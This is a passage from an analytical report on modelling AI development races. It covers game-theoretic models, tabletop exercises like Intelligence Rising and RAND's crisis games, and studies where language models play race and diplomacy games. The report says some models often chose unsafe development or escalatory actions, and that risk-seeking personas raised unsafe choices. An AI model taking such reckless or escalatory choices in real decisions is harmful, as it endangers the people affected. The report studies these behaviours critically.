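Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. Extra teams increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

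Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would change who wins. Once teams know their own capability, it is less clear whether they should also learn their rivals'. In the table, doing so makes no difference at high enmity and lowers the risk at low enmity. But with two teams, µ at 5 and enmity at 1, it raises the risk from 5% to 19%. This is because the winner then takes risks whenever the two teams are close in capability, whereas with secret capabilities it takes risks only if both are weak, which happens less often.

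### When only the follower's enmity matters

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement. The calculations below use unequal enmity, so they extend the paper and are not among its results.

The three steps above use the follower's payoffs but never the leader's. The leader's enmity has no effect because the leader wants to win in any case. Even if it didn't care who won, it would prefer its own project, which is safer than the follower's would be. The leader's safety is therefore *D* divided by the follower's enmity. With a lead of 0.3:

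| Leader's enmity | Follower's enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.75 (average) | 0.75 (average) | 0.4 | 60% |

The two unequal races involve the same pair of attitudes, yet one is almost twice as dangerous as the other. A model that gives both teams the average enmity is wrong about both races, and it can't show that the danger changes when the teams swap places. Even a modeller who has no idea which team will lead should calculate both cases and average the results, which gives a safety of 0.45, instead of averaging the enmities, which gives 0.4.

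Averaging would also mislead her about policy. Reducing the follower's enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety, while the same reduction in the leader's enmity has no effect. If the United States is ahead, the model implies that American developers can be more cautious when China expects to fare tolerably well after an American victory. A credible American promise to share the benefits could therefore make the American project safer.

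When there are several followers, the one with the lowest *D*/*e* limits how safe the leader can be. Suppose one follower is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.5, and another is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1. The nearer follower would allow safety of 0.6, but the more distant one would allow only 0.4. A scenario that records only the closest rival's lag, as Anthropic's rule does, would leave out the follower that sets the limit.

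### Adding luck

In real research, the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing for a dangerous technology, where the leader's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × difference in scores)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. When it is 0, the result is a coin toss, and when it is very high, the rival with the better score almost always wins. With *m* at 10, a rival whose score is 0.3 higher wins 95% of the time.

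Luck gives the leader's enmity some influence, because the leader might now lose. Solving their model for the same lead of 0.3, with *m* at 10 and unequal enmities (again an extension), gives these chances of a safe outcome:

| Leader's enmity | Follower's enmity | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 59% |

When both sides start with an enmity of 0.5, doubling the leader's enmity lowers safety by seven percentage points, while doubling the follower's lowers it by 29. The follower's attitude still matters far more, so the lesson about averages holds.

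Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety is then more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. Rivals with this knowledge relax if they turn out to be far apart and cut corners if they turn out to be close. In the paper's main example, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6 and more dangerous above that, so publishing capabilities might help early in a technology's development and do harm near the end.

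Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. They argue that reliable information could have prevented the rush. But they offer only one case for each combination of secrecy and gap size, which is too few to test the model.

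They also let states hold different views of how bad a disaster would be, and suggest that democracies may fear one more than autocracies do. A careful state takes less care when its rival cuts corners, so one reckless state makes both projects riskier. The risk is greater still if the losing side also tests its technology, because each state then bears some of the danger that the other creates.

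### Rivals with unequal connections

Developers also differ in how many others they compete with and influence. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates about a thousand developers on a network. Each either always follows safety precautions or always ignores them. Ignoring them saves money and speeds up development but risks losing everything. After each round, a developer may copy a neighbour, and is more likely to copy a successful one. In this evolutionary model, strategies spread by imitation, and no developer calculates a best response.

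When all developers compete with one another and the prize is close, recklessness spreads at some levels of risk even though safety would be better for the group. If ignoring precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the chance of losing everything is between 33% and 78%. At lower risks, recklessness is better for the group too, while at higher risks developers choose safety without regulation.

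Recklessness is less common within that range in networks where a few developers, called hubs, have many links and most have few, because hubs tend to prefer safety and others copy them. Forcing the hubs to be safe makes many of the others safe too. When the prize is distant, hubs prefer to take risks, but making just the largest hub permanently safe usually leads all the other developers to become safe. Intervening this way would be a mistake if the risk were low, because it would stop useful innovation.

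However, Cimpeanu and colleagues report that the benefit of unequal connections almost disappears when they divide each developer's winnings by its number of links. Hubs are influential because they earn more in total and others imitate high earners. The model also suits an industry of many small developers better than a race among five companies and two governments. In the model, a disaster harms only those who took the risk, which is hard to reconcile with the fears behind most superintelligence scenarios.

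### Paying the follower in technology

A leader might also persuade its rival to drop out. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a pact like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the follower stops pursuing the dangerous technology in return for some of the leader's discoveries. In each period, both states decide whether to do research, which produces discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. The first state to reach "transformative AI" gains a lasting advantage. Under the pact, the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap stays constant, and the race resumes if either side cheats.

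When the prize is large and ordinary AI advances are fairly valuable, the pact works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, it works when the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind would rather try to win, and a leader three ahead would rather race than share. If ordinary advances are worth little, a follower far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If they are worth too much, the rivals race whatever the gap.

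Money wouldn't work as well as sharing technology, because a leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to threaten to return to the race. The two states don't need perfect monitoring. The same offer could succeed in one year and fail in the next, so a scenario modeller should check the gap between the states on the date of the offer.

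### When pausing is in a state's own interest

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with an enmity of 1 never considers a disaster worse than a rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows a disaster to be much worse. It models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. Pausing makes a state's system completely safe but slows the state somewhat, while racing leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to its rival, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe reduces both states' payoffs by *C*. Luck also affects the race, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

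The outcome depends on how large *C* is. If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × *q* − 1,

where σ is the amount of luck and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A similar formula covers a rival that races. With *W* at 1, so that losing safely is worth nothing, and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these results:

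| Frontrunner's lead | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When neither state leads, a state that thinks a catastrophe is five times as bad as victory is good will pause if it trusts its rival to do the same. When one state leads by 0.2, it may pause alone, because it would still win 62% of the time. The trailing state then races unless it is quite afraid of a catastrophe. When neither leads, reducing *W* to 0.7 or doubling σ makes a mutual pause possible once *C* reaches about 0.8.

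The paper gives both states the same *C*. If their values differ, the laggard's view can decide the outcome. With a lead of 0.2, both states pause if *C* is 2 for the frontrunner and 4 for the laggard. The laggard races if those values are swapped or if both states have the average value of 3.

A pause in this model is a delay to make the technology safe, after which one of the two states still wins, so the result has little bearing on a permanent ban. The paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also argues that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and government summits. These are evidence of more concern about AI, but not of how a president would weigh a catastrophe against a Chinese victory.

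### Rivals that can respond as they go

In most of these models, each side chooses only once, although real developers can speed up or slow down when they see what others are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms respond to each other continuously by choosing any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, and whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

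If the risk is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, the firms can keep pace with safety research, and racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. They differ because two firms that race together partly cancel each other's gains, while a firm that races alone keeps its full gain. In the middle case, both firms would earn more if both slowed down, but neither can bring this about alone if it expects the other to keep racing.

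The leader behaves differently here than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where its lead lets it take more precautions. In the cooperative equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both proceed at the speed of safety research. If safety research is too far behind, the leader doesn't wait. A rule like Anthropic's, which ends the promise to delay when the lead disappears, could lapse just when joint restraint would have to begin.

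Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead internally before its rival notices. Suppose λ is 0.75, the discount rate is 3 and the other values are as before. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, racing secretly is then more profitable than restraint if the delay between development and release exceeds about 0.27 units of time. In that time, a racing firm could build capabilities that would raise its profit by about 70% if its rival stood still. Inspectors who could see unreleased models would shorten the effective delay.

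### How much weight the results can bear

All these models leave out a lot. Fudenberg and Koh and Stafford and Trager go beyond one-off choices, but both papers model only two players. Fudenberg and Koh's firms differ only in how much progress they have made. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists similar limits for its model, in which two identical players would suffer equally from ruin.

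A more serious problem is that nobody has measured the payoffs. No survey or market price shows whether China's enmity is 0.5 or 0.9, and no known method converts a six-month lag into a lead of 0.3. Most of the models also treat a state as one rational decision-maker. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that an American government also has to win elections, which may lead it to make choices that harm the country in the long run. Players also may not behave as the equilibrium predicts. Researchers have begun to study this by having language models play such games, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

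Modellers reply that a simple model shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on. In the disagreement about secrecy, for example, Armstrong and colleagues found that public information could be much more dangerous than private information, and Emery-Xu and colleagues traced much of that result to the assumption that the better team always wins. Without a model, two analysts might never have noticed that they disagreed about how much luck affects who wins.

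This defence supports using the models to compare assumptions, but not to produce a probability of disaster. If the lead is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the follower's enmity is between 0.5 and 1, the leader's safety could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A forecaster can't do much with a range that wide, but she can still use the formula to decide what to research next. It implies that she should spend more time on how the follower views defeat than on how badly the leader wants to win.

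## Playing out decisions with people and language models

A formula can only cover choices that the modeller has already thought of, which leaves out many important decisions in an AI scenario, such as what a Chinese leader would do on learning that an American company was months away from superintelligence. One way to explore these decisions is a tabletop exercise, in which people play the actors and an umpire decides the results of their choices. Language models can also play the actors, which makes it possible to run thousands of games instead of a few dozen.

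### How a tabletop exercise works

Players know only their own side's secrets and face opponents who are trying to beat them, whereas an author writing alone knows every actor's secrets and often has an ending in mind.

Besides the chief executives and AI lab heads of Alphabet and Tencent, the semi-structured game in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* has an American president and secretary of defense and a Chinese president and defence minister. Each turn works roughly like this:

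1. The players negotiate with one another.
2. Each organisation chooses some public actions and some private ones, which its rivals don't see.
3. Each organisation divides its AI talent among projects. A technology tree shows which discoveries unlock which others, and players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project, so extra talent makes success likelier but not certain.
4. The umpire decides the results, then announces the public ones to everyone and gives the private ones to the teams concerned.

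Suppose Alphabet secretly puts all its talent into one advanced system. The Chinese president notices only that Alphabet has stopped releasing products, and suspects a military project. He orders a cyberattack, and the American secretary of defense, who didn't know about Alphabet's project either, takes it for the start of a war. An author who knew there was no military project might never have thought of this escalation.

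Players are told to pursue their role's goals realistically but not too cautiously. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something they would give only a 10% chance. Afterwards, the umpire reveals the secrets, and players say what surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with.

There is some evidence that role play improves forecasts. The paper cites research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they imagined themselves in the other side's position, but groups that acted out the roles against each other came much closer to the real decisions. However, nobody can yet run the same test on a race to superintelligence.

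### What happened in 43 games

The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a later version of this game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. Four teams represent two governments and two companies. Each team takes up to two policy actions per turn and divides its research effort between technologies.

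Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 participants each. The other games usually had 8 to 12 participants, from groups such as AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. At least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

The table lists some of the patterns remembered by the game's three main facilitators, who act as umpires. The last column gives a rule or ruling that may have encouraged each pattern.

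| What players did | How often | What may have encouraged it |
|---|---|---|
| Stole rivals' research or models | Very common | Teams have a "cyber power" score, which also counts towards winning |
| Attacked a rival that was about to build the most advanced AI | In quite a few games | Each team has its own victory conditions |
| Broke an agreement to slow down or build AI jointly | Usually at least one party, in the few games with such an agreement | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply |
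| Regulated AI only after problems appeared | In most games | Companies' progress creates new problems unless governments act first |
| Nationalised Chinese companies more easily than American ones | Often | American nationalisation has to pass extra checks |
| Deployed the most advanced AI without delaying for safety | In every game where a team deployed it | Dice decide whether the AI is safe |

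Some of these findings are therefore partly assumptions. The extra checks on American nationalisation represent opposition in Congress and the courts, which is reasonable, but a modeller can't treat the difficulty of nationalisation as something the players discovered. The behaviour of China and its company is more informative because their players often sat together and planned as one team, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate actors and hadn't told them to cooperate.

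The facilitators also found China steadier than the United States. Agreements often suffered when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, while Chinese teams acted fairly consistently to reduce risk. But the rules call for an American election every two turns, so American policy has more chances to change. The facilitators add that even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

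No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Since then, real companies have delayed models over safety, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, though the stakes were lower than in the game. Players may also be bolder than real executives because the game is nearly over when they make this choice and they won't have to live with the results.

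The facilitators conclude that good outcomes almost always needed coordination, and that countries should start building trust years before they need it. They describe how often things happened with words like "often" and "quite a few" instead of probabilities. That caution is sensible because they completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on memory and some reports for clients. They also acknowledge that they designed the game, influenced its stories and compared notes with one another, so their three accounts aren't independent.

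### Improving on a few games

Even 43 games can't rule out fairly plausible events. If players would delay deployment in 6% of games, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing no delays in 43 games (0.94⁴³). Even this assumes that the games are independent and that players choose as real leaders would.

Repeating the game doesn't help if the players all think alike. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, a combined 7 in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore, and 8 online. Most players found the game by word of mouth, and many were already interested in AI risk. They may take the danger more seriously than a typical minister would, and may know little about how decisions reach China's leaders.

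The umpire's judgement matters most when a story depends on several contested actions. Suppose a covert project has to hide its chips, recruit researchers and survive a cyberattack. If the umpire gives each step a 50% chance, the project succeeds 12.5% of the time. At 70% per step, it succeeds 34% of the time. Players could find either estimate reasonable.

Organisers can reduce these problems in several ways:

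- Run the same scenario with groups from different professions and countries, including people who have worked for the governments they play.
- Have players repeat the scenario in their rivals' roles.
- Write down the odds for common actions beforehand, and have two umpires rule separately on the others.
- Record each decision when it happens, along with the alternatives the players considered.
- Replay important turns with a different ruling or dice roll.

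RAND, an American research organisation, has repeated its exercises the most. Girven, who works on the programme, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run and almost six runs per scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, played by 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of another crisis.

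These exercises have a narrower purpose than Intelligence Rising. Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Players form a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and recommend an American response. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Repeated runs can show whether different groups of Americans recommend the same thing, but no opposing Chinese team reacts to their recommendations.

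### Language models in a two-company race

Language models would solve the problem of numbers if they behaved like the people they replaced. *Humans Are More Diverse* tests this with a simple game. In each round, two companies secretly choose safe or unsafe development, then see what the other chose. Safe work adds 1 unit of progress and unsafe work adds 1.5. Unsafe work also earns more in the short term:

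| A company's choice | Earnings if its rival is safe | Earnings if its rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine on average. The company with the most progress wins a prize of 100, or the two share it if they tie. A winner can then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with a probability of

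maximum risk × share of its choices that were unsafe.

The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race. A losing company keeps its earnings and faces no setback.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two companies that always choose safety get 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it wins the whole prize and can expect (8 × 1 + 2.4 + 100) × (1 − 0.6/9), or 103. But if both are unsafe in every round, each can expect only (9 × 2 + 50) × 0.4, or 27. A small lead is therefore very valuable, but if the rival responds with unsafe choices of its own, both companies can end up worse off than if they had stayed safe.

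The researchers compared seven models, each playing against itself, with people from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. They had records from 60 players for each model and from 340 people. The table shows how often each chose unsafe development in the first five rounds. It also shows a separate analysis that sorted players into types based on how people had played.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters | Other types |
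|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 0% | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% |

Most models were much more cautious or much more reckless than the average person, but GPT-5.4-nano's rate was close to the human average. The models were also less varied. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves without predefined types and found eleven patterns. People used all eleven, while two patterns covered every Claude Opus 5 record and three covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's records didn't fit any common pattern.

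Averages can also hide extreme behaviour. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development 33% of the time on average, but it did so almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

People's choices depended largely on what their rival had just done. In a statistical model that predicted unsafe choices, the rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight for people but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, which was more sensitive to who was ahead. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people, at 51%, but was much more cautious overall. A modeller who matched only people's average rate of unsafe choices could therefore still get their reactions to a rival wrong.

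Changing a language model's prompt from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, willingness to gamble, as tested before the game, had almost no relation to how they played. If a modeller tells a language model that China's president is cautious, the caution in the results probably comes from that description.

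A model may also play plausibly without understanding the game. In a separate test, the researchers asked an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. The seven models in the comparison might do better, but a modeller should check that they understand the game before treating their moves as strategy.

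The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. Five of the seven models were small or fast versions, and the leaders of AI companies might play differently from the people in the experiment.

The lack of variety can matter even if the average is right, for the same reason that correlation between developers does. If half of all executives would cut corners, at least one of four independent companies will do so 94% of the time. But if the modeller runs half her simulations with a model that always cuts corners in all four roles, and half with one that never does, at least one company will cut corners only 50% of the time. Mixing different models within each game would help, though she still wouldn't know what mixture matches real executives.

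### Language models as governments

Two studies from 2026 put language models in more realistic roles. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as MBA students at American universities. The four simulations covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented one government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six options. All but the wildfire simulation had a second round.

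| Model | Same choice as students, round 1 | Same choice as students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time, so by the second round the models did little or no better than chance. This is a bad sign for long scenarios, in which each decision depends on earlier ones. But the study doesn't show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first, and students aren't a reliable guide to what presidents would do.

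Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The students fell somewhere in the middle, with some models more severe and others less. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation and included little adversarial reasoning, so a modeller who read only the explanations might miss the escalation.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) describes a much larger simulation of American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. Language models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, they chose from eight actions, including making an offer, applying economic pressure and conceding. Eight models took turns in the roles across 3,604 games.

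The wording of the prompt made a large difference. In the English-language games, players chose escalatory actions 10.7% of the time under the basic prompt, 10.9% when the prompt emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, and 28.6% when it presented an American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility. The choice of model mattered about as much. Claude Opus 4.7 chose escalatory actions 8.4% of the time, and Kimi K2.6 did so 31.7% of the time.

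Adl and Williams also worked backwards from the choices to the preferences that would best explain them. They assumed that the value of an action is

*α* × own gain + *β* × reciprocity − *γ* × inequality − *δ* × broken norms − *η* × broken promises,

and found the weights that made each model's choices most likely. Claude Opus 4.7's weight on norms, *δ*, came out at 4.64, while Kimi K2.6's was −1.17, as if breaking norms made an action more attractive.

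These weights shouldn't be used as national preferences in a scenario, because the published table gives one set per model, combining all six roles. The 4.64 therefore mixes Claude's choices as Denmark with its choices as Russia and the United States. DeepSeek's weights don't represent China's preferences either, since the game had no Chinese role. In tests with known weights, the method's estimates were also off by 56% to 106% of the range of true values, so Adl and Williams trust the signs and rankings more than the sizes.

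Another problem with the data is that some games didn't use language models. Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of the 3,615 game files as mock runs, in which a program generated the moves, and 270 as uncertain. They classify no Danish or Chinese game as real, and treat only the English results as confirmatory. But the size of the English sample shows that 317 of its games, about 12%, are mock runs.

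This undermines the study's finding that the United States sometimes gains concessions over Greenland without coercion. The United States did so in 58 games, 32 of them with DeepSeek V3.2 playing its role. Only nine of the 58 were in English, so at least 23 of DeepSeek's 32 were games that Adl and Williams don't classify as real. A modeller could still include a negotiated deal in a scenario, but the study isn't a sound basis for estimating how likely one is.

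### Using the results in a forecast

Both methods can suggest options and reactions for a scenario. People are probably better at finding moves that nobody had listed, since players in the 2019 game sometimes proposed new organisations or products that the rules didn't cover. *AI 2027* shows one way to use such material. It draws on its writers' exercises, but the writers chose the events of the story themselves.

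Games played by language models can also show how often an outcome occurs, but these frequencies describe a particular model with a particular prompt. A modeller can use them to see how much her results depend on wording. If a Chinese blockade of Taiwan occurs in 10% of games under one reasonable description of China's leaders and 60% under another, she knows that the description needs better evidence and that she shouldn't just report the average of 35%.

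A scenario writer needs evidence from outside the games to estimate how likely a response is. Suppose that a trailing China responds with a cyberattack in five of 12 games, a blockade in four and an offer of talks in three. She can include all three responses in her scenario, along with any that the players discussed but rejected. She then asks several forecasters separately how likely each response is, giving them the history of comparable crises but not the counts from the games. If they put the blockade at 5%, she has reason to ask why players chose it in four games, but not to raise the estimate to 33%.

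Language models are also useful for testing an exercise before people play it. If several models all win with the same trick, such as hoarding talent until the last turn, the organisers can fix the rules before asking officials for two hours of their time.

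## Combining actors' choices and testing which ones matter

Once each actor has a list of possible strategies, the modeller has to combine them into whole scenarios. Six actors with four strategies each give 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. A computer model that takes ten seconds per run could run them all in about 11 hours, but a team that needs a week to write each scenario would take 79 years. The modeller therefore has to discard most of the combinations. She also needs to know which actors' choices change the result, so that the scenarios she keeps differ in those choices.

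### Removing contradictory combinations

Morphological analysis is a common way to reduce the number of combinations. The modeller lists the options for each actor or uncertainty, compares them two at a time, and rules out every combination containing a pair that can't occur together. This takes less work than checking each combination separately. Six actors with four strategies each produce 4,096 combinations, but the modeller has to judge only 240 pairs of strategies, 16 for each of the 15 pairs of actors.

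A small example has three actors:

| Actor | Options |
|---|---|
| American government | Set no limits; order a pause at home; sign a pause treaty with China |
| Chinese government | Race to superintelligence; put adoption first; sign a pause treaty with America |
| Leading American company | Continue at full speed; pause |

These options make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. A treaty needs both governments, which rules out eight. If we assume that Washington enforces its orders and treaties, the company can't continue at full speed under either, which rules out three more. In four of the remaining seven, America sets no limits, China races or puts adoption first, and the company chooses freely. In two, America orders a pause without China, and in the last there is a treaty.

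In one of the seven, the company pauses by itself while China races. This is unlikely but not contradictory. Deleting it as unrealistic would give it a probability of zero, and nobody could then use the scenarios to ask what such a pause would achieve.

Checking choices only in pairs can also miss impossible combinations. Suppose three developers each plan to buy 40% of next year's AI chips. Any two of these plans fit together, but all three would need 120% of the supply. The modeller has to check totals like this separately.

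### How three published sets cut the number

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 candidate parameters for its scenarios and kept nine, dropping those it considered mainly causes or consequences of the others. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. That gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The methodology lists four exclusions, which alone would leave 210. The Centre reduced the number further, to about ten, by grouping similar combinations and judging which ones mattered most to policymakers.

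Only one of the four exclusions rests on a contradiction, and that depends on how a narrow lead is defined. The exclusion rules out combining a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of all its competitors, with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is a global safety agreement. The list of parameters defines a narrow lead as less than one year. An American front-runner would contradict that, but a Chinese one wouldn't, because if America is behind, its lead is also less than one year. The explanation of the exclusion instead describes the narrow lead as at least one year, so an American front-runner would meet both conditions.

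Another exclusion removes scenarios in which powerful open-weight models don't lead to large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. This is sensible for a planning exercise, but it means that the share of scenarios in which open-weight models cause harm reflects the selection and isn't evidence of how likely that harm is.

Actors' choices partly determine one of the published set's two main axes, whether development is centralised or decentralised. In the Big AI scenario, for example, the United States moves to restrict open models after a series of deepfake crises, and investors demand closed ones.

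At least one scenario keeps the actors' aims fixed while varying the technology. In the Plateau scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets in early 2027 on a training run five times larger than any public model's. The scenario has two endings. In one, the run disappoints and investment collapses. In the other, it succeeds, and four months later an open-weight company publishes a comparable model. Outsiders soon remove the model's safeguards, and hackers use it to attack businesses and local governments. The actors make the same choices until the endings diverge, so comparing the endings shows the effect of a technical surprise.

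The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios from 2023. For the original set, officials and more than 70 experts chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. Morphological analysis and a related method reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The update separates job losses from adoption, making six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. In principle this allows 15,625 (5⁶) combinations, but the update still has five scenarios.

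The Office leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can test policies against the scenarios. The American and Chinese positions vary between scenarios. In Open Frontier, China is the leading supplier of AI outside the United States and Europe, while in Take-Off, the United States controls access to the best systems and China is close behind. Leaving out British action matters little for a forecast of who builds superintelligence, but it makes the scenarios a poor forecast of British unemployment, because the government would presumably respond to mass job losses.

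Take-Off is also the only scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply, and it combines this with weak security, weak cooperation and concentrated control. Readers therefore can't tell from this set of scenarios how much each factor contributes to the danger. A second take-off scenario with strong cooperation would help to separate their effects.

The third set, *2028* (2026), comes from a company, Anthropic, and describes two futures that differ in what the US government does. In the first, the government closes loopholes in its chip controls, stops Chinese developers from copying American models and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the government fails to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants the government to restrict, so it would gain from the policies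 that lead to the good outcome.

China has the same aims and the same weak chip industry in both of Anthropic's futures. In both, Beijing doesn't retaliate against tighter controls, for example by withholding rare earths. Three American policies also change together. Each could happen or not, which makes eight combinations, but Anthropic describes only the futures where all three happen or none do, so a reader can't tell which policy matters most. Actual policy has been more mixed, with Washington loosening some chip controls and tightening others.

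Anthropic also expects a large American lead to make safety talks with China more productive. Stafford and Trager's model gives some reason to doubt this, because a leader that is far enough ahead in the model would rather race than share.

| Set | Combinations at the start | Published | Actors held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | 512 | 5 scenarios, 10 endings | In Plateau, the leading company, which makes the same bet in both endings |
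| Government Office for Science | 32 in the 2023 version | 5 scenarios | The British government, which takes no action |
| Anthropic | None listed | 2 scenarios | China, which keeps the same aims and doesn't retaliate |

None of the three gives probabilities for its scenarios.

### Generating scenarios by automated planning

Morphological analysis produces end states, such as "treaty signed, company paused", but doesn't show how the world could reach them. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) works this out with automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions. It finds the different outcomes that a limited number of events could produce and returns one story for each, whereas an ordinary planning program searches for a way to reach a goal it has been given.

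An analyst first has to describe the subject to the program:

1. She lists the possible actions, with the conditions that each requires and the changes it causes.
2. She states what each actor wants, and which facts can never be true together.
3. She chooses the questions that distinguish one outcome from another, such as which countries are at war.
4. She sets the starting situation and the maximum number of events.

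The program rejects stories in which an actor does something that neither serves its aims nor responds to what another actor did. It also rejects events with no causal connection to the rest of the story, and outcomes that everyone expected.

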